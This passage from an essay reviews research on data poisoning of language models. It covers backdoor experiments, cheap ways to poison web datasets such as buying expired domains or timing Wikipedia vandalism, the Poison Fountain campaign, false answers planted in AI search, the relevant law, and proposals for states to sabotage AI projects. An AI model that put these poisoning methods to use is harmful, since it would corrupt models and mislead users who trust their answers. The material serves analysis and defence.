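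*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption. It found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, however much clean text the models trained on. This makes hidden backdoors look much easier to plant than before. But it provides little evidence about general degradation, which a developer would notice in its own tests.

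### Buying a share of a dataset for $60

When researchers still measured poison as a percentage of the training data, they wanted to know whether an outsider could control even a small percentage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had assumed this was possible, and they found two ways to do it.

Many collections of captioned pictures are only lists of web addresses and captions, so everyone who uses one has to download the pictures again. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of pictures. Some known attacks needed no more than that percentage. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled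 between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections they studied. But the buyer couldn't change the captions, which limits what the new pictures could teach a model.

The other way is to vandalise Wikipedia articles just before the site publishes a copy of all its articles, which it does on a predictable schedule. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the published copy keeps any false text that was there when it was made. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training corpus.

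Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. The publisher of a picture list can add a cryptographic hash for every picture, so that users can reject any picture that has changed. Wikipedia can copy its articles in random order, or hold new edits back long enough for trusted moderators to undo the bad ones. Six of the ten collections adopted the recommended hash checks. These checks also reject pictures that their owners have merely resized. And as file sharers found with songs, a hash can't show that the original was any good, so it doesn't protect against a website owner who serves false code from the first day.

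In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They showed that an attacker could afford to poison a small share of the data in a few badly protected datasets, but their work left the impression that poisoning would cost more as datasets grew.

### What Souly and colleagues did

To test whether it does, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

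The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in its input. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and they judged text to be noticeably broken if it rose by more than 50. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The models still wrote coherently when the trigger was absent.

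The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the poison less effective.

Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours, since gibberish might have been a special case. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little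 difference. They saw the same pattern when fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This is strong evidence for the backdoors the researchers tested, but 250 is not a general figure for how many documents it takes to spoil a model. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real saboteur would have to get them past curation. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would need more examples.

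They also didn't put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued Pythia's training on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The earlier studies they cite don't settle whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive chatbot training. Yiming Zhang's team found that gibberish backdoors survived instruction tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another team found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but that team hadn't planted them during pretraining.

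### Why a rare trigger needs so little

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of how groups can influence learning systems, which helps explain the result. It studies a group whose members all change their own data in the same way, such as freelancers who add unusual formatting to their résumés so that a platform's software learns to associate it with a certain skill. The group's influence depends on α, its share of the data, and ξ, the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal (here, the formatting).

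In a simplified form that assumes the platform learns perfectly, the signal works in at least this fraction of cases:

S ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If one résumé in a million already has the formatting, a group that contributes about one in 100,000 résumés is guaranteed a 90% success rate. If one in a hundred has it, the group must contribute about 9% of the résumés for the same guarantee. The group has to outweigh only the other data that contains its signal, so it can be smaller when the signal is rare.

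Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each one with skills. When group members could change both the text and the skill tags, they succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. The researchers then scrambled some of the other résumés' tags, and the group needed even fewer members because the model could learn less from the rest of the data.

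In the extreme case, a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, so ξ is zero and the formula sets no minimum share. The formula can't give a minimum number of documents either, because it assumes unlimited data, while a real model needs enough examples to learn the pattern. For the gibberish backdoor, that number seems to lie between 100 and 250. The theory fits Souly and colleagues' result well, but it concerns software that sorts things into categories, so it only suggests why they got that result.

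Gauthier and colleagues give another reason for absolute numbers to matter. A group can pool its members' data to estimate which change will be most effective, and its estimates improve with more members, even if they are a small share of the total. The researchers conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

All this assumes that members act together. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that enough noise in how members carry out the plan can cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60%. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from almost 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was trying to influence the same system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives limits that depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals match.

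The same problem would affect anonymous saboteurs. If 250 people each planted one document with a different trigger, each trigger would appear in only one document, and probably none would work. The saboteurs would have to agree on a single phrase, and developers can find out a phrase that hundreds of strangers know.

### General degradation needs a share

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything can't avoid competition in this way, because her documents compete with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much damage she would do. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design and schedule, and they compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. They defined the loss of quality,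 Δ, as the proportional increase in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.01 means that perplexity is 1% higher. Halder and colleagues found that Δ follows an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε is the poison rate. C sets the overall level of damage, and a determines how fast the damage grows with the poison rate. If a is 1, twice as much poison does twice as much damage. If a is 2, it does four times as much, but tiny amounts do almost none.

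Simple theory predicts that a should be 2. Training brings a model to a point where its error is lowest, and a little poison moves it a short distance away. Near that point, the error grows with the square of the distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. Halder and colleagues suggest that models learn some rare patterns very slowly, and that a little poison can greatly change what they learn about these patterns. They consider this mechanism plausible but say it still needs testing.

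Suppose, for illustration, that C and a in the law are both 1. A saboteur would then have to supply 1% of the training tokens to raise perplexity by 1%. If a were 1.2 instead, she would need about 2.2%. A poison rate of 0.00016% was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model, but it would raise perplexity by only 0.00016% in the first case and by even less in the second, increases too small for any developer to notice.

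The table compares adding 250 poisoned documents with poisoning 1% of the training data, assuming documents as long as the ones Souly and colleagues used. The last row extends their rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a model with 500 billion parameters, far larger than any they tested.

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71,000 |
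| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.5 million |
| 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 60 million |

Both C and the exponent a were higher in larger models. A higher C increases the damage, but a higher a reduces it because the poison rate is always below 1, and at low enough rates a has the larger effect. If the trend continues, small amounts of poison will do even less general damage to the biggest models. But Halder and colleagues caution that the law may change at very low poison rates.

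Every poisoned example in the experiments contained the same trigger, followed by gibberish or a switch into French, so a model could learn to keep these examples separate from ordinary text. False articles without a trigger might do more harm. Perplexity might not reveal that harm, because a model trained on fluent but false code still learns what code usually looks like.

A saboteur can supply a bigger share of the training data on a subject by choosing a narrower one. Nightshade does this with pictures of a single concept, and Graf and colleagues expect the web to be easier to saturate in languages with little text online. The owner of the main website about an obscure programming language may supply a large part of what a model learns about it. She could make the model bad at that language, but a developer with a billion users might not care.

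### How many attempts 250 documents would take

Most poisoned pages never reach training. For a comment planted on somebody else's website, the chance is the product of the rates that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, text extraction and filtering:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, a saboteur would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 surviving documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. A website owner, who doesn't need a comment section, would need about 6,300 pages in the crawler's store if those pages survived at the same rates. To poison 1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the commenter would need more than a billion attempts.

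These figures show only the scale of the task, because they combine two quite different experiments. The planted comments were readable English and averaged under 40 words. Souly's documents were much longer and contained long stretches of gibberish, which ordinary filters are more likely to reject. Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of having a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the public ones in the study.

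Instruction tuning then weakens the poison's remaining effect, especially in larger models. In the largest model Graf and colleagues trained, it cut the shift towards the favoured company from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points at the highest poison rate.

A backdoor might last longer than this. The questions about companies in the experiment were ordinary ones, which instruction tuning gives a model a lot of practice at answering. Instruction tuning may never include a strange trigger phrase, so it may do little to change how the model responds to one. Nobody has yet followed a small number of poisoned documents from the open web through curation, pretraining and realistic later training.

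### Harm that the developer's tests miss

Poison can also do damage without a trigger and without lowering a model's general scores. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, using 1,000 statements per false fact. They trained matching models on the true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

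The researchers then had the models play a game in which a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The rule picked the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the misled models than with their truthful counterparts. But the misled models' answers also caused other mistakes, and overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points.

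A correct answer to a direct question didn't guarantee a good decision either. With 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model switched from the right city to the planted one on 63 boards. On 26 of them, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly, so a developer who checked only the direct answers would have missed those 26 errors.

General exams were even less informative. Tian and Rizoiu tested one misled model on more than 14,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. It scored only 0.31 points lower than its truthful counterpart, a gap that could be due to chance.

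They also trained a model on real Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterwards, 15 of its 36 accounts of the fires included arrests for arson, compared with one in 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts hadn't mentioned arson.

The experiments show that users can get bad answers from a model that passes its developer's tests, but the doses were too heavy to show that a few false web pages would have the same effect. The Facebook posts made up 1.76% of the extra training, a far larger share than any single falsehood could realistically have in a pretraining corpus.

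### What this means for a threat

Backdoors are easy to plant but badly suited to bargaining. A backdoor doesn't hurt the developer until someone triggers it, and the first person to suffer is probably a user. If it only produces gibberish after a phrase that nobody types, nobody suffers. If it makes a model write insecure code, the user's customers may lose their data months before anyone traces the fault to the model. The developer may eventually pay for this in lawsuits and lost business, but a loss it doesn't foresee can't affect its decision to take the data.

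A saboteur who announced the backdoor would tell the developer which trigger to look for. A saboteur trying to degrade the model's general performance wouldn't need to announce anything, but would struggle to supply enough poisoned documents, and a million of them are much easier to notice than 250.

Someone might reply that the threat of poisoning costs developers money even if nobody plants anything. Since the 250-document experiment, no developer can rule out a backdoor just because its corpus is enormous. It has to pay to check where its data came from, look for suspicious patterns, and test finished models for hidden behaviour.

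This reply works for a saboteur who only wants to make AI development more expensive, but it works less well for one who wants developers to change their conduct. In the decision model, a developer complies only if doing so lowers its risk enough, and this fear hardly depends on whether it complies. A developer that respects every artist's opt-out still has to worry about criminals, foreign governments and anyone else who can publish a web page.

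Because the number of documents needed is fixed, this gets worse. Suppose 5,000 documents with the same trigger are spread evenly over sites that object to AI training, and 250 are enough to create a backdoor. A developer that drops half of those sites still collects 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as needed. It has to drop more than 95% of the sites before it is any safer. If the harm depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, dropping half of the sites would remove a good part of it.

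Fear of backdoors, like fear of Nightshade, could still push some developers towards licensed data, but a developer would have to replace almost all of its untrusted data to get much protection.

Most developers will probably find it cheaper to improve their defences. Souly and colleagues argue that publicising poisoning attacks helps the defender, because the saboteur has to choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A method that finds hidden backdoors also works against saboteurs who would never accept a deal.

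## Poison Fountain and the aim of damaging all AI models

In January 2026, three months after Souly and colleagues published the 250-document experiment, The Register reported that an anonymous group was asking website owners to feed bad data to AI crawlers through a project called Poison Fountain. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the group's members worked for major US AI companies, based only on the word of The Register's source. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that a little malicious data can badly impair a model.

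Poison Fountain is an online service that supplies faulty text and code. Website owners can hide links to this material in their pages or have their servers pass it to crawlers. When atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter shared a sample and challenged the others to spot the errors at a glance. The sample was a program for calculating how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracted the satellite's altitude instead of adding it.

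Running that calculation would produce an error message, because subtracting the altitude makes the program take the inverse sine of a number greater than 1. A developer that checked only the code's syntax would probably keep it. Zhang and colleagues found defects in about two-thirds of the samples they examined, and the code passed a public filter almost as often as ordinary code did.

### A campaign without a demand

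The Nightshade team wants developers to license art, and many owners who set crawler traps want crawlers to obey robots.txt. Poison Fountain's organisers, by contrast, write that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", and that in response "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The Register's source called Poison Fountain a weapon and said that "what's left is weapons" because nobody could stop the technology now that it had spread around the world.

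That statement includes no condition a developer could meet to end the harm. If a developer paid every artist and obeyed every robots.txt file, its models would still fall within the stated aim because they are machine intelligence systems. The developer could protect itself by no longer collecting web pages, but the organisers don't promise to leave such a developer alone.

One commenter on Hacker News hoped that the poison might work like copy protection, so that companies that paid for data would get real data and companies that stole it would get poison. Another replied that the campaign's site didn't read like that at all. The service's behavior supports the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that it returns generated content for every address on its site, including the one for robots.txt, so even a crawler that checks there for the site's rules before collecting anything gets poison.

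A website owner can still use Poison Fountain as a deterrent by sending its output only to crawlers that ignore her notice. She then makes the demand herself and assures developers that she will spare crawlers that comply, though they may doubt her restraint because she uses Poison Fountain.

As its organisers describe it, Poison Fountain is closer to attrition (wearing an opponent down through repeated losses) than to deterrence. Attrition is simpler in some ways, because the saboteur doesn't need to know who took her data and the developer doesn't need to know who spoiled it. But it requires far more damage. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained 20 from taking the contested data, so a threat could work if complying reduced the expected loss by a little more than 20. To make the developer give up AI altogether, the expected loss would have to exceed everything it hoped to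 earn from AI. If it hoped to earn 1,000, the poison would have to do 50 times as much harm.

Poison Fountain is poorly suited to doing that much. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that the documents in the experiment all contained the same trigger followed by gibberish, whereas the service produces something different every time. Without a shared trigger, its output should mostly cause general degradation, and that could take tens of millions of documents. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on Poison Fountain's output, so the harm per document is unknown.

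### The argument from delay

Supporters don't have to believe that developers will ever give in, because they can count a delay as success. One wrote on Hacker News that people will eventually either die or make AI developers stop, and that any period in which AI is worse gives them more time for real action. If AI could kill everyone, a delay of even a few months might be worth a lot, because governments could use the time to agree on limits. The argument also explains why the organisers offer no terms, since a company that met some narrower demand would still be building the AI they fear.

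But the other commenters doubted that the campaign would cause the necessary delay. They said large developers have teams working on data quality, and that these teams could practise filtering on the campaign's output. Much recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and bad web pages don't directly affect that stage. One commenter who made this point added that developers still have to retrain their basic models on newer data to keep them up to date, which poison would at least make more expensive.

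The extra expense might hurt new companies most, since they have less money for filters and no web pages saved from before the campaign. One commenter asked whether Poison Fountain would strengthen the existing oligopoly. Another replied sarcastically, implying that industry insiders with shares in those companies would have a motive to do that. There is no evidence that the organisers have this motive, but nobody can rule it out while they remain anonymous.

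Another objection is that developers will carry on anyway and release less reliable models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that big commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter their data, and that the greater danger is to systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. But Poison Fountain could only harm those systems if they took in public web text. A hospital's own records don't come from a crawler, so Poison Fountain would threaten the hospital mainly through a general model it had adapted.

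One supporter welcomed less reliable models because people would then lose trust in AI. That might happen if the errors were obvious, but the campaign's errors are meant to be hard to spot, so many users would believe them.

AI models still improved quickly throughout 2026. If Poison Fountain has slowed that progress, the delay has been too small for outsiders to see.

### One maintainer and many websites

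In February 2026, Poison Fountain's developer created a Reddit community for the campaign. Zhang and colleagues collected 306 threads from it, up to mid-June. The developer wrote 53.6% of the 291 posts whose author they could identify, and 22.9% of the 3,182 comments. In 39.5% of the threads, somebody claimed that the poison worked, and in 16.3% somebody expressed doubt. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most participants promote it, discuss it or question it.

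Poisoning was a minor topic in the other communities they studied. They counted an "action" whenever a post proposed, announced, asked how to use or seriously discussed a particular way of resisting AI, so the 3,312 actions they found are posts about resisting AI rather than acts of resistance. Only 151 of these posts (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. Most posts about Nightshade went into a separate category for tools that alter images, but even if all 465 mentions of Nightshade counted as poisoning, the share would be at most about 19%.

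The true share could be lower, because the researchers' search missed most actions that didn't name a tool, such as opting out of training. It could also be higher, because their 25 communities didn't include r/poisonai, a group unconnected with Poison Fountain's own community. That group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

Few of the people who discuss these tools seem to run them. Zhang and colleagues found 57 threads in which someone claimed to have deployed any of nine well-known tools. They also checked eight public sites that Reddit users had named as serving generated content, and described one as an independent Poison Fountain deployment. Site owners who use the service without telling anyone wouldn't appear in these counts.

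The campaign can adapt quickly because it has one maintainer. Between February and June the maintainer announced 11 new versions, and each took effect on every participating website without the owners doing anything. By contrast, artists have to alter their pictures again to benefit from a new version of Nightshade. One maintainer could also stop supplying poisoned data to every site at once, which a leaderless group can't promise to do.

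The campaign could end just as suddenly if the maintainer lost interest or a court shut down the service. Even a thousand participating websites would do little to prevent this, because they all draw on the same feed. Developers can also request as many samples as they like and train a detector on them, much as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade. They would find it harder to block the poison by its source than file sharers did with the decoy firms, because crawlers receive it from the participating sites' own addresses.

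Website owners have to trust the maintainer too. One Hacker News commenter warned that a server that passes on whatever a "poison" service sends, without checking it, could be hosting material that somebody else doesn't want to host. The owner would then have to explain to readers, or to the police, why it was on her site.

### False answers in live search

The poisoners' best-known successes came in AI search, where a false page can have an effect within a day. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them.

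Despite the title of Schneier's post, this happened through live search, not training, because no developer could have trained and released a new model in a day.

Germain told Pierre-Louis, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that a Business Insider reporter had tried to beat him by inventing a later contest and declaring herself the winner, but the AI still named him as champion. He thought his version had the advantage because other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. Claims about an invented contest also have no accurate pages to compete with, so the trick would be much harder to play on a well-documented subject.

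DuckDuckGo made a more serious mistake in June 2026, when its Search Assist feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Members of r/poisonai had been posting that he caught it from Vice President JD Vance. The answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's page on *DuckDuckGo*. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blamed both the coordinated posts and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources.

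This was also live search. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer from it. Dellinger lists the models behind the company's AI tools, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, so its training can't have included posts about June 2026.

In principle, a saboteur who wants to bargain would do better to plant false search results than to poison training data. The harm is quick and visible, the answer often links to the page responsible, and the saboteur can end the harm by taking the page down. But the company can also end it. DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the answer and planned updates. Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem he had found and were working on it. None of the companies offered in these replies to collect less data or to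 pay for it.

Reddit left r/poisonai alone because the group "is clearly satire", a spokesperson told AdNews. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told the same magazine that AI companies are prepared to accept some poison from Reddit because they learn so much from everything else on it. If he is right, they expect some damage and have decided to keep collecting the data anyway.

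Wilkowski (2026), a critic of AI, recalls in *AI poisoning* that Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, which wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. He thinks such stunts expose the limits of AI systems fairly easily, but finds it hard to regard them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Three academics at Monash University take a more favourable view in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff (2026) republished in April. They compare data poisoning with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience, even if it is illegal, when AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that harm people's privacy, work or safety. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the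 stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described civil disobedience as a public act by people who give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows their fellow citizens that they are sincere and respect the law in general. Rosa Parks, whom the academics also mention, broke Alabama's segregation rules in front of other passengers and let the police arrest her. Poison Fountain's organisers announced their campaign and gave their reasons, but they remain anonymous, and their method works only if developers fail to recognise the false pages.

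Secrecy doesn't always make law-breaking wrong. People who hid fugitive slaves could hardly have given notice, but their justification was that they were rescuing someone in immediate danger, not that they were appealing to the public's sense of justice. Poison Fountain's organisers could offer a similar justification if they were right about the danger from AI and if their poison did much to reduce it, though the second point is harder to defend.

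Another difficulty, which the academics raise themselves, is that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could add to the harm that the poisoners want to prevent. In the boycott that followed Parks's arrest, the bus company lost fares and the boycotters went without buses, whereas some of the harm from poisoning falls on users who took no part in the dispute. The boycotters also had a demand that the authorities could meet, and they returned once segregation on the buses ended.

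### What the law forbids

Poisoning may be legal, in which case it isn't civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. The Monash academics say only that criminal penalties may apply under US or British computer misuse laws. These laws concern interference with other people's computers, and a website owner has the obvious defence that she put the text on her own site and the developer's crawler requested it.

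| Place | Main law | What it forbids, in brief | What appears to be untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Knowingly sending information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation | Whether false pages "damage" a computer when the developer chose to train on them |
| Britain | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Unauthorised acts that someone intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about | Whether a crawler's operator consents to receive whatever a site sends |
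| European Union | National laws under a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems | Seriously hindering a system by putting data into it, intentionally and without right | Whether worse answers from a model amount to serious hindrance |

In a 2006 British case about a teenager who flooded his former employer with emails, the High Court held that a company's consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a crawler's operator likewise consents to receive ordinary pages but not pages written to damage a model.

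Poison Fountain's organisers would struggle to deny intent, because they have publicly said they want to inflict damage. British law and the EU directive also cover some people who supply tools for computer offences, so the organisers could be at legal risk even though other people's websites deliver the poison. A website owner who told crawlers to stay away and sent false text only to those that came anyway would have a better defence. An employee who secretly altered their company's training data would have almost no defence.

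The academics add that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. This matters most for people with accounts, such as users who feed a chatbot false information. A website owner who never agreed to the terms can argue that they don't apply. The EU's AI Act instead places a duty on developers, requiring those who build high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning.

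To win a case about damage, a prosecutor or developer would generally have to link particular pages to particular harm. Developers would struggle to make that link for the same reason they struggle to tell whose poison is in their models. Being hard to trace makes a saboteur safer in court but also reduces their influence over what developers do.

An explicit demand could also worsen the artist's legal position. The US act makes it a separate offence to threaten to damage a computer in order to extort money or anything else of value. In England, demanding money with threats can be blackmail, unless the person believes that she has reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to enforce it. An artist asking for a licence fee could more plausibly claim to believe this than a stranger demanding money to leave a developer alone, but she would still be taking a risk. Demanding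 that developers obey her notice is safer than demanding payment, and a campaign that makes no demands avoids the problem.

Anonymity protects Poison Fountain's organisers from prosecutors and, if they do work for AI companies, from their employers. But it also prevents developers from checking who they are or what they would accept. Ransomware gangs are also anonymous, but they can collect payments because victims can see whether their files are restored, and a gang that restores them gains a reputation under its assumed name. Poison Fountain's maintainer could try something similar by switching off the feed for a month. But developers would have no quick way to see the benefit, because a model trained that month could still use poisoned data that a crawler had stored the month before.

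## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and sabotage threatened by states

Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage every AI model and offer developers no terms. A government that feared a rival's AI could instead threaten to sabotage one project, state its conditions for holding off, and negotiate. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence based on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

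Mutual Assured AI Malfunction concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A country with sole control of it might dominate all the others, and a country that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect them to sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should try.

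The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In Snyder's terms, MAIM relies mainly on denial.

### From espionage to open attack

The sabotage would become more severe if the rival carried on:

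1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert saboteurs make the project go wrong. Insiders might tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers might degrade the training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres, for example through their cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. Wider hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

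*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that such a ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether milder methods are enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested several ways to keep the escalation ladder stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they would sabotage and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this is delicate, because security has to keep terrorists from stealing a model but still let rival governments spy on the project and sabotage it.

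Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is not a proposal to poison the web. An insider who alters one developer's training data can choose the target and the time, whereas a poisoned web page may reach any developer, including those in the saboteur's own country. Barnett and Scher list "poisoning training data on the internet" among the methods a country might use, but they leave open how effective it would be. A government could coordinate a backdoor much better than hundreds of strangers could, but it could not control which models learned it.

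Others have discussed data poisoning by states for different purposes. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind adversaries' military AI to gain an advantage in future wars. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, since the adversary isn't supposed to know about it. For defense, INSS, an Israeli security research institute, recommends that governments treat public datasets as potential enemy targets and assume in their planning that some poisoning will occur.

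### Knowing when a rival has gone too far

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that the target knows will bring a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that developers can approach this point gradually, automating a little more of their research each month. A rival may have very little time to act once it is sure that a developer has crossed the line.

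By October 2026, it had become harder to draw a line between tolerable and intolerable automation of AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering and that the early stages of AI improving itself were arguably already visible. A government that wanted to sabotage a project would now have to explain why it objected to this year's automation after tolerating last year's.

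Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about vagueness, but automation inside a company is much easier to hide than a power grid failure, so a state could cross a vague line without its rivals finding out.

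AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a nonexistent AI project, or miss a better algorithm while watching the chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been following China's AI industry for years.

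Inspections would reduce both mistakes, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. Drawing it there would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

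### How reliable the sabotage has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation: a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well try. Some simple arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose a project costs K, would be worth G if it succeeded, and has a probability p of being stopped by sabotage. If abandoning it is worth nothing and the state cares only about averages, it will give up only if

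(1 − p)G < K.

To be a deterrent, the sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time if G is ten times K, and more than 99% of the time if G is a hundred times K. World dominance might be worth far more than a hundred times K to a government, so even very reliable sabotage might not deter it.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would be so reliable. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

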